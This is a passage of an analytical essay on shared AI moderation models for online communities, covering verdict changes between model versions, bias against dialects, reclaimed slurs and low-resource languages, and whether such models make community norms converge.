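Accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose an old model and its replacement judge the same 1,000 comments and each make 100 mistakes. If they have 40 mistakes in common, the update corrects 60 verdicts and introduces 60 new mistakes. Both versions are 90% accurate, but 120 verdicts have changed. In the main experiment by Gomez and colleagues, changing only the random seed would have flipped about one verdict in 12.

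Real updates usually change far more than the seed, as was the case with the two versions of GPT-3.5 that Kumar and colleagues compared. Changing suppliers could be even more disruptive. When Fasching and Lelkes tested moderation services, OpenAI's rated positive statements about some extremist groups as almost certainly acceptable, while Mistral's rated them as almost certainly hateful. If a platform switched from that OpenAI service to that Mistral one, its verdicts on those statements would reverse overnight. A historical society discussing those groups might notice the change long before the platform did.

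An improvement on average can also hide damage to a particular community. Suppose an update corrects 500 mistakes across a site and introduces 100 new ones. The site has 400 fewer mistakes overall, but all 100 new ones could be in one small forum whose members use an unusual kind of humour. If its moderators had spent weeks rewording a rule until the old model applied it as they intended, they would have to start again.

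Platforms could detect many changes in verdicts before a model update takes effect by running the old and new versions on each community's past comments and showing its moderators where the verdicts differ. Reddit has promised to warn communities before a better model switches on dormant rules, but that promise doesn't cover rules that are already on and that the new model interprets differently. Moderators are less likely to notice this kind of change because their settings stay the same.

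## Whose speech does a shared judge flag too often?

If a model associates a dialect with rudeness, its false flags will fall mostly on people who write in that dialect, in every community that uses the model. The best-studied case is African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans and some other people use.

### How a dialect comes to look offensive

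Toxicity classifiers learn from posts that annotators have labeled offensive or harmless. The annotators typically see the text but not who wrote it or to whom. If they don't use a dialect, they may mistake its everyday expressions for insults. The classifier then learns to associate features of the dialect with the label "offensive". Every community that uses the classifier inherits the error, including communities whose members wouldn't have made it.

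Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced the first two steps in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. In their example, Perspective, a scoring tool owned by Google's parent company, rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic. But speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as an inoffensive way to say the first.

In two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, annotators more often chose "offensive" or "abusive" for tweets that were probably in African American English. A classifier trained on the first set labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in that dialect offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white Americans. A classifier trained on the second set falsely labelled tweets "abusive" at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

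Overall accuracy would have given the opposite impression, since the first classifier was correct on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the others. That was possible only because annotators had labelled the great majority of the dialect tweets offensive, so a classifier could score well by labelling nearly all of them offensive.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether prompting annotators to think about dialect or race changed their judgments. They asked new groups of annotators whether tweets could be offensive to anyone. Annotators given no extra information said yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English, compared with 33.1% for those told a tweet's likely dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the author's likely race. Thinking about race also significantly changed whether the annotators themselves took offence, but knowing the dialect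 did not.

Some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the new labels weren't necessarily more accurate. But every group labeled the same tweets, so part of the tweets' apparent offensiveness came from what annotators didn't know about the writers. A model given only a comment and a two-word rule has just as little information about the writer.

### How much of the gap is about a few words?

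Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern with five sets of labelled tweets. Sap and colleagues also used two of these sets, so the studies are not fully independent. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each set, then ran it on tweets by people who mostly used language associated with either Black or white Americans. The largest gap was for a classifier that labelled as offensive 17.3% of tweets from the group using Black-associated language and 6.5% from the group using white-associated language. Another classifier's rates for harassment were much closer, at 3.2% and 2.3%.

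Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still flagged tweets in the Black-associated group as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in the comparison group (2.3% against 1.2%). Choosing annotators who care about discrimination evidently doesn't prevent this disparity if they misread the dialect.

Nobody had checked whether the tweets in this test were abusive, so the two groups may have differed in what they wrote. One form of a racial slur, which Black Americans often use harmlessly among themselves, appeared in 2.25% of the first group's tweets and 0.15% of the second's. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing this word, most gaps shrank and a few reversed. The classifier that had shown the largest gap labelled 57.8% of the first group's tweets containing the word as hate speech, and 64.5% of the second's.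 A few words therefore explain a good part of the bias, though usually not all of it.

These classifiers were crude by current standards. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a later but still fairly old open classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. This test has the same weakness, since Ghimire assumed all 20,000 tweets were harmless.

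### What commercial services flag

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested moderation services that websites use, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective. They sent the services about five million queries between March and August 2024 and compared the results with human labels.

In the worst single result, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only half of the 400 were toxic. Error rates also varied greatly with the material. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless statements in one dataset and 42.3% in another. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the rate on a real forum.

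Hartmann and colleagues tested whether mentioning a group was enough to change a score by replacing the name of a majority group with that of a minority in otherwise identical sentences. Terms for LGBTQ people raised scores in every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, while "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. The effect was fairly small for terms for women and Black people. Terms for Latino people usually got slightly lower scores than "white" did. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

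Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false flags to find the causes. Dialect explained 1% to 7% of each service's false flags, and reclaimed language up to 10%. Neutral sentences that named a group accounted for 15% to 27% of the false flags from every service except Perspective. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often the services flag harmless comments in dialect. If few of the test sentences were in a dialect, it could account for few of the errors even if the services often flagged its speakers' harmless comments.

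### Do newer language models have the same bias?

Studies of dialect in newer language models mostly measure behaviour other than moderation verdicts. One study examines reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train language models, so a reward model biased against a dialect could pass that bias on to a model later used as a judge.

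In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies in which one was labelled better. They used a set of rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American English, then checked whether the models still scored the better reply higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. All 17 also scored the mainstream versions of replies higher than the translated ones.

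The models may partly have been reacting to awkward writing, since speakers of the dialect had rated text from one of the translation tools as only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 models tended to score African American English higher, though the difference wasn't significant for two of them. This test was also flawed, because the texts weren't replies to anything and the models had to score them without a prompt.

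*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a less reassuring result with real tweets. It paired each tweet with a translation into standard English and asked six open models whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. The two versions got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of those differences may come from the translation, but a model that misreads the tone of a friendly remark could easily misjudge whether it is civil.

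*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), a study of refusals, found a gap in the other direction. The two open chatbots it tested refused requests on sensitive subjects less often when the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English than when it was in standard English. They refused more often when the user wrote "I'm Black Male" in standard English. However, the study used only one invented instruction for each dialect, and deciding whether to answer someone is different from deciding whether to leave their comment up.

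None of these three studies had a current model judge comments in dialect against a community's rule. The bias is well documented in older classifiers, and newer models show signs of related problems, but the size of any gap in a tool like Rules Hub is unknown.

### The same sentence about different groups

A judge can also treat people unequally depending on whom a comment is about. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent language models for this using HateCheck, a published set of test sentences. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups in turn, changing nothing else, and asked the models whether each sentence was hate speech. The models were making moderation decisions, but on artificial sentences and without any community's rules.

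All four models did well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless ones passed) between 95.3% and 96.6%. But two of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4.

Hy4 Preview classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. This contrast appeared in its explanations for 22 of the 30 templates where it had missed hate against women. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, but they are what a moderator would read in a log.

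Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The gaps for women shrank only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 Preview missed more hate against immigrants, with its gap for them growing from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A moderator who adds a list of protected groups to a rule might therefore get little improvement for the groups on the list and worse protection for those left off.

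GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of that gap disappeared when Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. Eight of the model's 13 false flags on sentences about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups.

### Reclaimed slurs

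Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur used against them and say it with affection or pride. HateCheck includes the hateful sentence "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights". A model that judges sentences by that word alone will get one of them wrong.

In the original HateCheck study (2021), Röttger and colleagues found that four systems correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, though they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this evidence and suggests that the systems had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but few slurs used in solidarity. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) gives the similar explanation that models trained mainly on outsiders' use of a slur overgeneralize from it.

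In a 2021 study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, Dias Oliva and colleagues ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through a toxicity-scoring service. Many of the drag queens' accounts got higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. Drag queens often trade mock insults, partly to practice dealing with real hostility, and the service scored these insults as if they were sincere.

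Information about who is speaking is hard to use, though it would seem to help. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimated from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author was likely to be LGBTQ, then used that estimate to judge slurs in Italian and Spanish. It did about as well as a strong system without this step. A platform that tried this would also be guessing its members' sexuality, and many would object even if the verdicts improved.

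Communities that have reclaimed a word don't all want it used in the same way. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concludes that automated moderation fails to capture these differences in attitude. Suppose one lesbian forum has a slur in its name, and another wants the word removed even when the use is friendly, because its older members remember hearing it shouted at them. Both have the rule "no slurs". A judge that applies this rule the same way in both forums will be wrong in at least one of them.

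### Languages with little training data

Speakers of some languages face both wrongful removal of their posts and unchecked abuse. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who work on detecting harmful content or building language tools, mainly for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. These languages are called "low-resource" because developers have little good text for training models, although the first three have at least 80 million speakers each.

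The experts blamed a shortage of text, but also the platforms, which hold large amounts of it and restrict researchers' access. Developers fill the gap with machine translations or, for Quechua, with old Bible translations and colonial-era writing, which are poor training material for recognizing online insults. Hateful language also changes. A researcher who works on Swahili recalled that people spread hatred during Kenya's 2007–08 election with a word meaning "spots", while in 2022 they used a phrase from a popular song.

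Some methods that work in English fail in other languages. Many older systems reduce words to a root before classifying them. In Tamil, this can turn a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into one meaning "sprout", so the system misses the harassment. Large language models generally don't need that step, but the experts said these models are also designed around English. The interviews help explain why systems fail, but they can't establish how often they do.

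Sabadin and colleagues measured the error rates of five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The two strongest were guard models, which developers train to screen requests to chatbots. The table gives their results in four of the languages. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult (some quoted hate speech to oppose it), and the hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing.

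| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models could barely distinguish hateful Hindi from harmless Hindi, although their false flags alone would suggest that they treated Hindi speakers best. As a result, one model let most Hindi text through, while PolyGuard often flagged harmless text and often missed hateful text.

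A more capable model didn't solve this, and it widened the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often each system scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. The average across nine languages rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for the much larger one in the table, but Arabic rose only from 55% to 59% and Hindi stayed at 54%.

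Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes safety software, and they tested the guard models on a task the models weren't designed for. General-purpose models may do better. A community that writes in Hindi or Arabic would still be unwise to assume that a judge that works well in English will work as well in its language.

### From people to communities

Errors about people become errors about communities because people who write alike often gather in the same forums. Suppose a shared judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments in a certain dialect and 5% of all other harmless comments. In one community, 80% of harmless comments are in the dialect, and in another only 5% are. Their false-flag rates are:

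First community: 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 5% = 9%

Second community: 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.25%

For every 1,000 harmless comments, the first community gets 90 false flags and the second about 53. If moderators have to review every flag, the first community's volunteers do much more needless work. If the tool removes comments directly, the first community's members lose many more harmless comments. The platform-wide rate would show little of this difference. It would be 5.1% if 2% of all harmless comments on the site were in the dialect.

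People who use the dialect in the second community still have 10% of their harmless comments flagged, so the community's lower overall rate doesn't make it fairer to them. Because they account for only about 5 of the 53 false flags, moderators may never notice a pattern. The moderators may also know the dialect no better than the annotators did, and approve the mistakes when they review them.

Volunteer moderators could show the same prejudice before forums used models, but some teams knew the dialect better than others. A shared judge has the same 10% rate in every forum unless local moderators correct it. This bias differs from the arbitrary verdicts that Gomez and colleagues measured, which were also unevenly distributed but could either flag a post or allow it. A model trained on a community's own decisions might avoid some of these errors if those decisions were fair.

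Over-flagging a dialect can make enforcement across communities more alike or less alike. If the two communities in the example have identical norms, the judge creates a difference in enforcement that neither wanted. But if the first community welcomes teasing that most other forums would remove, a judge that mistakes the teasing for abuse pushes enforcement there towards their stricter standard. Removal rates alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to know what each community's moderators would have kept.

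Comparisons between communities also need a lot of comments. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that even if a judge had the same 10% error rate for ten groups, tests with 100 comments per group would show a gap of about 9 percentage points between the best- and worst-served groups by chance. Among thousands of communities, some would therefore look badly treated when they weren't. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two communities in the example, a researcher would need roughly 730 harmless comments from each, by a standard calculation. Comparing comments in the dialect directly with other comments, across many communities, would take only about 430 of each, because each community's average mixes the two kinds of comment and so shrinks the difference.

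## Would the norms themselves change, and not only their enforcement?

A shared model's errors would do more lasting damage if members came to accept them as their community's standard. No published study appears to have tracked communities' norms before and after they adopted a shared language model, so nobody knows whether this happens, but there is evidence about some of the ways it could. Members might learn the model's standard from removals, and moderators might reword rules to suit the model. Moderators might also judge so few cases that they stop noticing when a rule needs revising, and new communities might start with the model's standard and never develop another. Any of these could change a community's norms, but norms would become alike only if different communities moved towards the same standard.

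### What members learn from enforcement

In the earlier example of 100 mildly rude comments, the support group's moderators would remove 35 more than the football forum's, while the shared model would remove only 5 more. Suppose that members agree with their moderators at first, and that each year their standards move a tenth of the way towards what the model enforces. After t years, the gap between the two communities would be:

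gap = 5 + 30 × 0.9^t

It would shrink from 35 comments to 32 after one year, about 23 after five and about 15 after ten. The one-tenth rate is invented, and the real rate could be zero if members ignore the model or moderators correct it. Even at this rate, a six-month study would find very little change.

There is good evidence that people respond to rules they can see. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment on r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days, Matias pinned the rules to the top of some of 2,190 discussions, and the moderators arranged not to know which ones showed the rules. Pinning the rules increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70% on average and raised the chance that a newcomer's comment followed the rules by 8 percentage points.

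That could still leave moderators with more to remove. In the month before the experiment, they removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. At that rate, 100 comments would include 52 violations, while 170 comments at a 44% violation rate would include 75.

Matias notes that the software could observe only people who commented, so the rules may have changed how newcomers behaved or which newcomers joined in. Either could change a community's norms. If the support group became more tolerant of sarcasm, some members might get used to it and others might leave. The departures alone would make the remaining members more tolerant on average. But the newcomers to r/science were following a standard that its moderators already had, and they may have followed it without agreeing with it.

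In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied the effect of removals themselves, using 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scored comments for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Comments just above a threshold are much like those just below it, so comparing what happened after each is close to a randomised experiment.

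People whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less often afterwards. They also posted less at first, but that effect faded sooner. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other participants broke the rules less often too. Hiding comments had no statistically significant effect on either group.

The other participants probably improved because they had one less comment to provoke them, not because they had learned a norm, since Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything. People whose comments were deleted did get a warning, but it is hard to tell what they learned from it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured rule-breaking by how often Facebook later hid or deleted comments, so someone who learned to word threats in a way the software missed would also seem to have improved.

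Both experiments make it plausible that enforcement changes what people post. They don't test whether a bereaved member who sees sarcastic replies stay up for a year comes to think such replies belong in the community.

### Rules written for the model

The wording of moderators' rules could change much faster than members' opinions. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that communities may rewrite rules to avoid misinterpretation by AI, until their guidelines "become what the generative AI system can operationalize". The guidelines would then change as language models changed. Members could still debate the public rules, but the model would apply a prompt, which moderators might keep secret to make it harder to evade.

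This short position paper has no data of its own. To support the point about rewriting, Neumann and colleagues cite research by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in human speech after its release. If people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without meaning to, moderators might also pick up its way of phrasing rules. But this is very indirect evidence that norms would change, since people can start saying "delve" in lectures without changing their minds about what counts as rude.

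In a workshop described in *Collective Intelligence Online* (Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), moderators tried an early AI tool that let them enter their community's rules, see how it judged comments, and adjust the wording. Having this control made them less anxious about automation. Moderators therefore seem willing to reword rules for a model, at least when a tool is designed for that.

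Whether rewording their rules makes communities more alike depends on the new wording. Suppose the model keeps removing friendly jibes from the football forum under the rule "be civil". A moderator could add that members may mock each other's teams and excuses but not each other's families. The model would then have a fuller description of the local norm, and the forum's rules would differ more from those of other communities.

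Another moderator might find that the model applies "no low-effort comments" badly and replace it with "no comments under ten words". The new rule would forbid a thoughtful nine-word reply and allow a long, empty one. If many communities made the same substitution, their rules would converge on what the model handles well, as Neumann and colleagues fear. Dropping the rules that the model couldn't enforce would have the same effect. The moderator who reportedly complained that Rules Hub could handle only two of their community's eight rules would have had reason to consider dropping the other six.

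Neumann and colleagues therefore identify a real risk, but they don't show that moderators will narrow their rules more often than they will explain them better. Better models should also reduce the pressure to narrow rules. But a rule that a community has already narrowed may stay narrow, especially if the moderators who remember the original have left.

### What moderators do besides reach verdicts

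Neumann and colleagues also argue that moderators who no longer apply the rules lose expertise, which weakens their community's ability to govern itself. A study by Abonizio and colleagues gives some idea of what might be lost. They interviewed 26 moderators and 13 members from 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky, and observed some of the moderators' private discussions.

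All 13 communities had what the researchers call "release valves", times or places where moderators relaxed the written rules. One subreddit banned self-promotion but allowed it on "Promo Fridays". A Discord community about UFOs banned personal attacks and spam but had a channel where members could insult each other for hours. Even in that channel, moderators removed racist slurs and bullying.

A model could easily follow a written exception for Fridays, but other decisions depended on knowledge that moderators might not think to write down. In one subreddit, a regular posted "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. A senior moderator didn't think it was a threat, but removed the comment because the phrase had started fights before.

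Reading comments that broke the rules also showed moderators when a community was changing. One subreddit grew from 15 million to 20 million members in about a month, and its moderators realised that many of the people breaking its rules were confused rather than malicious. They pinned explanations of the norms and temporarily limited who could post. If a model had removed those comments automatically, the moderators would have seen the number of removals rise but might not have learned why.

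Abonizio and colleagues also saw less admirable deliberation. Given the same evidence, two moderators sometimes reached different conclusions depending on their standing in the community. The sample was small, and some of the researchers worked for Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed a moderation tool from the findings. The study helps us understand what moderators do, but it can't show that they would stop doing it if they used a shared judge.

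The best quantitative evidence suggests that volunteer moderators become more involved after their communities adopt moderation bots. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* examined 156 subreddits and found that volunteers did 20.9% more policing after adoption, particularly of subjective rules. They were also more likely to stay on as moderators, and in larger communities they gave more explanations and suggestions.

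But those bots mostly did routine work, which left volunteers more time for cases that required judgment. A language model can take over many of those cases too, so the result may not apply to it. The volunteers might use the extra time to discuss the model's mistakes and improve the rules, or they might log on less often. The study also measured what moderators did and didn't test whether communities' norms became more alike.

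### Communities that start with the tool

Regulars in an established forum can compare the model's decisions with what moderators used to allow, but a new forum has no such history. Its founder might write "be civil", switch on the model, and get a working standard of civility before the first members have argued about what the phrase should mean.

The r/science experiment found that people new to a community respond to signals about its rules, which gives some reason to expect an effect. But founders bring standards from other forums, choose which rules to automate and can reverse decisions they dislike. Reddit opened Rules Hub to new communities too recently for anyone to tell whether their norms are developing differently.

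### Norms that change after the model is trained

Rules about AI-generated content show how quickly communities can change their norms when they govern themselves. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of 80,290 English-language subreddits in the summers of 2023 and 2024. The share with a rule about AI rose from 1.76% to 3.18%. Among the largest 1%, it rose from 10.2% to 18.9%.

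The communities' rules about AI varied. Of 4,150 rules, 44% banned AI outright, 32% banned it with exceptions, and 24% required people to disclose its use, though some rules fell into more than one category. One community allowed AI-written salsa recipes if the person made the salsa and posted a real photo of it. Fewer than 1% of the rules required people to use AI.

In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025), 15 moderators described how their communities arrived at their rules on AI content. In r/CryptoCurrency, members could at first use AI for part of a post if they said so. After many people abused this and quality fell, the community voted for a ban. In r/museum, members protested against AI content and the moderators banned it. When the moderators slowly began to allow it again, other members protested. The researchers had looked for communities that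 restricted AI, so these accounts don't represent Reddit as a whole. But members started the change in r/museum, and they could do the same in a community where a model made most of the decisions.

Neumann and colleagues argue that a language model's decisions can only reflect how people used language in the past. This is less of a problem once a community has written down its new norm, because the model can read the rule even if nobody had thought of it when the model was trained. The problem is greater while the norm is unsettled, or when the written rule doesn't cover the hard cases.

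The rule "No AI-generated content" doesn't specify which uses of AI it forbids. A moderator of r/AskHistorians was happy for an expert to write an answer in German and translate it with ChatGPT, while a moderator of r/WritingPrompts rejected every use of AI. *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026) reports that in October 2026 r/opensource banned projects coded with AI. According to *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the ban, the new rules also excluded posts translated by AI. A shared model given only the rule "No AI-generated content" would have to treat a translated post the same way in all three forums.

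Popular AI also reports that r/opensource's moderators promised exceptions and, after a backlash, said they would revisit the rules. Three days after the announcement, the exceptions still didn't match the rules' sweeping text. A model that enforced that text would have been stricter than the moderators intended. If its verdicts had prompted them to write the exceptions down sooner, the community's norm might have become clearer without becoming more like other communities' norms.

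### How cheap enforcement could protect unusual norms

A shared model could even help communities stay different. Suppose a poetry forum wants every comment to mention something specific about the poem. Two volunteers can check 50 comments a day but not 2,000, and a keyword filter can't distinguish a specific remark from a vague one. As the forum grows, the volunteers fall behind and newcomers learn that "nice!" is good enough. A model that could apply the rule to every comment would keep the forum more distinctive than its moderators could.

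Automod may have had a similar effect. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) describes how moderation on Reddit struggled to keep up with growth until 2015, when the company built Automod into the site. Automod reduced the effort each moderation decision took, which the study says helped moderators maintain rules specific to their communities. The study offers a reasonable explanation of how moderation grew, but it doesn't measure how different the communities' norms became.

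The benefit depends on how well the model applies unusual rules. In tests by Kachwala and colleagues, GPT-5.2 applied rules about civility better than rules about relevance or low-effort comments. A similar model would save the poetry forum's volunteers more time on insults than on vague praise. They could still help the unusual norm by spending that time checking for vague praise themselves. If they left everything to the model, it would enforce the common rule against insults well and the forum's unusual rule against vague praise poorly.

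### A study that could settle the question

Communities' norms might converge even without a shared judge, so comparing them before and after communities adopted one wouldn't be enough to show that the judge caused the change. *Federating Governance* (Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong, 2026) examined 28,910 rules from 6,660 Mastodon servers, which had no shared judge. Rules about harassment, hate speech and illegal content dominated on small and large servers alike. The paper interprets this as "normative convergence", but its data come from a single period, so they can show only that the rules were similar, not that they had become more similar.

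A better study would also follow communities that hadn't adopted the judge yet. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of methods for studying online communities, says such comparisons must assume that both groups would have followed similar trends without the change, and that nothing else affected one group differently at the same time. Those assumptions are doubtful if communities choose whether to adopt the judge. Rules Hub is optional, as Horne reports, and moderators who want it may already be more willing to standardise their rules. Reddit could largely solve this by choosing at random which communities get access first.

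Researchers would save each community's rules every month. Once a year, they would ask a random sample of its members to judge the same few hundred comments by the standard they think the community should have. Members would not see the model's verdicts or learn whether moderators had removed the comments. Some people would take part every year and others would be new, which would help distinguish changes in members' views from changes in membership.

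The researchers would also record the model's own verdicts at the start. If the model caused convergence, members of communities that used it should move towards those verdicts more than members of communities still waiting for access. A general trend towards similar norms should appear in both groups. The comments would have to include many on which the model and the community disagreed at first, since members' judgments could move little closer to the model's on the others.

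The study would have to be large and run for a long time. Suppose unrelated causes typically make the gap between two communities drift by about 10 comments in 100 from one year to the next (a standard deviation of 10). To have an 80% chance of detecting the three-comment drop in the first year of the earlier example, researchers would need about 175 pairs with the tool and 175 without it. If the drift were no larger over two years, about 50 pairs in each group would be enough, because the expected drop would have grown to nearly six comments. Many people belong to several communities, so members of communities still waiting for the tool might pick up the model's standard elsewhere, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

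A smaller experiment could start with new communities. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, researchers created six subreddits, randomly assigned people to them, and surveyed the participants before and after four weeks of discussion. A similar experiment could give some new subreddits human moderators and others a shared model, though it would need to run much longer.

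Reddit's rollout allows a cheaper but weaker test. Researchers could compare subreddits created just before Rules Hub opened to new communities in August 2026 with those created just after, since few founders would have timed their subreddits around the announcement. But on 10 September Reddit extended access to communities that had never configured Automod, which probably included many of the slightly older subreddits. Those would have had only a few weeks' less access than the newer ones.

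## When is a common standard better than a local one?

A study could prove that a shared model had made communities' norms more alike without showing that anything valuable had been lost. Few people would miss a forum's custom of posting strangers' home addresses, though many readers of r/AskHistorians would miss its ban on jokes.

### The case for local norms

One argument for local norms is that members accept them by joining. *Trust and Friction* (2025) defines communities as groups that people have "voluntarily and freely joined", and argues that letting communities make moderation decisions can increase users' control. Someone who dislikes how a football forum talks can leave without losing a job or a vote, so the forum needs much less justification for its rules than a government does.

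But joining is weak consent if members have no say in the rules. *Modular Politics* (2020) points out that online networks typically give administrators and moderators unchecked power. Leaving is also hard if there is no similar community to join. And members can't consent on behalf of outsiders they attack.

Another argument for local standards is that it takes local knowledge to understand what a comment means. Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill (2019), in *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse*, give the example of "keep up the weight loss!", which is friendly in a dieting forum and dangerous in one that promotes anorexia. They argue that abuse-detection software should take community norms into account, because software that ignores them removes harmless posts and loses the community's trust.

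Their example also shows the limits of local knowledge. Members of the pro-anorexia forum understand the comment and would want to keep it, but knowing what a comment means to a community doesn't settle whether that community should have the final say.

Local standards can suit more people than a common one. Suppose 60 of 100 football fans enjoy mocking one another and 40 hate it. A single standard will disappoint at least 40 of them, while two forums with different standards could suit everyone. Communities can also try out rules, as they did with AI-generated content, and a bad rule then harms only the community that tried it. Separate forums work less well for small groups. If only 100 people in a country have a certain disease, splitting them by their taste in jokes may leave two forums too quiet to help anyone.

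### The case for a common standard

People's claim to equal treatment is strongest where they need protection. A woman who receives a threat in a gaming forum should get the same help as one who receives it in a knitting forum. But this argument doesn't extend to every rule. Someone who posts a joke in r/AskHistorians has done something different from someone who posts the same joke in r/Jokes, because only the first has interrupted a discussion that members wanted to keep serious.

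A common standard can also be more predictable. Someone who takes part in ten subreddits with seven rules each has 70 rules to remember. But local rules can be predictable if moderators display them and apply them consistently, and common rules can be vague. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) describes a case in which Facebook removed a post under its ban on praising or supporting dangerous individuals. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, found that the rule gave no examples of praise or support and did not list the individuals.

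The best argument for a common standard is that it can protect the people a community targets. Jurgens and colleagues note that some communities celebrate behaviour that others consider harmful, and cite r/fatpeoplehate, a subreddit for ridiculing fat people. All three arguments for local norms would have favoured leaving it alone, because its members had chosen it and understood its jokes, and anyone who disliked it could go elsewhere. But the people in the photographs that members mocked could not escape the ridicule by going elsewhere.

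Reddit has repeatedly tightened its site-wide rules in response to communities like this. *Hate Pages Banned as Reddit Tightens Rules on Violent Content* (Morris, 2017) reports one such change. But a platform's rules can have gaps too. The rule against hate in Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)* lists race, religion, disability and many other characteristics, but not weight. These are only examples, so the rule could still cover fat people, but a model would have to infer that.

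Many communities have too few moderators to maintain a standard of their own. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026), a study of WhatsApp groups, notes that administrators often adopt other groups' rules because writing and enforcing their own takes so much effort. A shared AI model with sensible default rules could help such a group more than the freedom to write its own rules, if nobody has time to enforce them.

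However, communities can share the work of enforcing rules and still keep their own standards. La Cava and Tagarelli used the same six models to apply the rules of hundreds of Mastodon servers. But communities without time to enforce their rules probably also lack time to explain them, so the model's defaults will decide more of their cases.

### Fraser's argument cuts both ways

To explain why local norms can't always prevail, Jurgens and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser's point that when a dominant group governs a public space, its norms about participation perpetuate inequality. They apply this point to communities that celebrate abuse, but in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), Fraser mainly criticizes the ideal of a single public arena in which everyone debates as equals.

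Fraser draws on histories of the clubs and associations where European men of the rising middle class discussed public affairs. These men claimed to set rank aside and judge only arguments. In practice, they shut out women and workers, and their manners were marks of status. So even without the formal barriers, people who spoke in a less respected style would have been taken less seriously.

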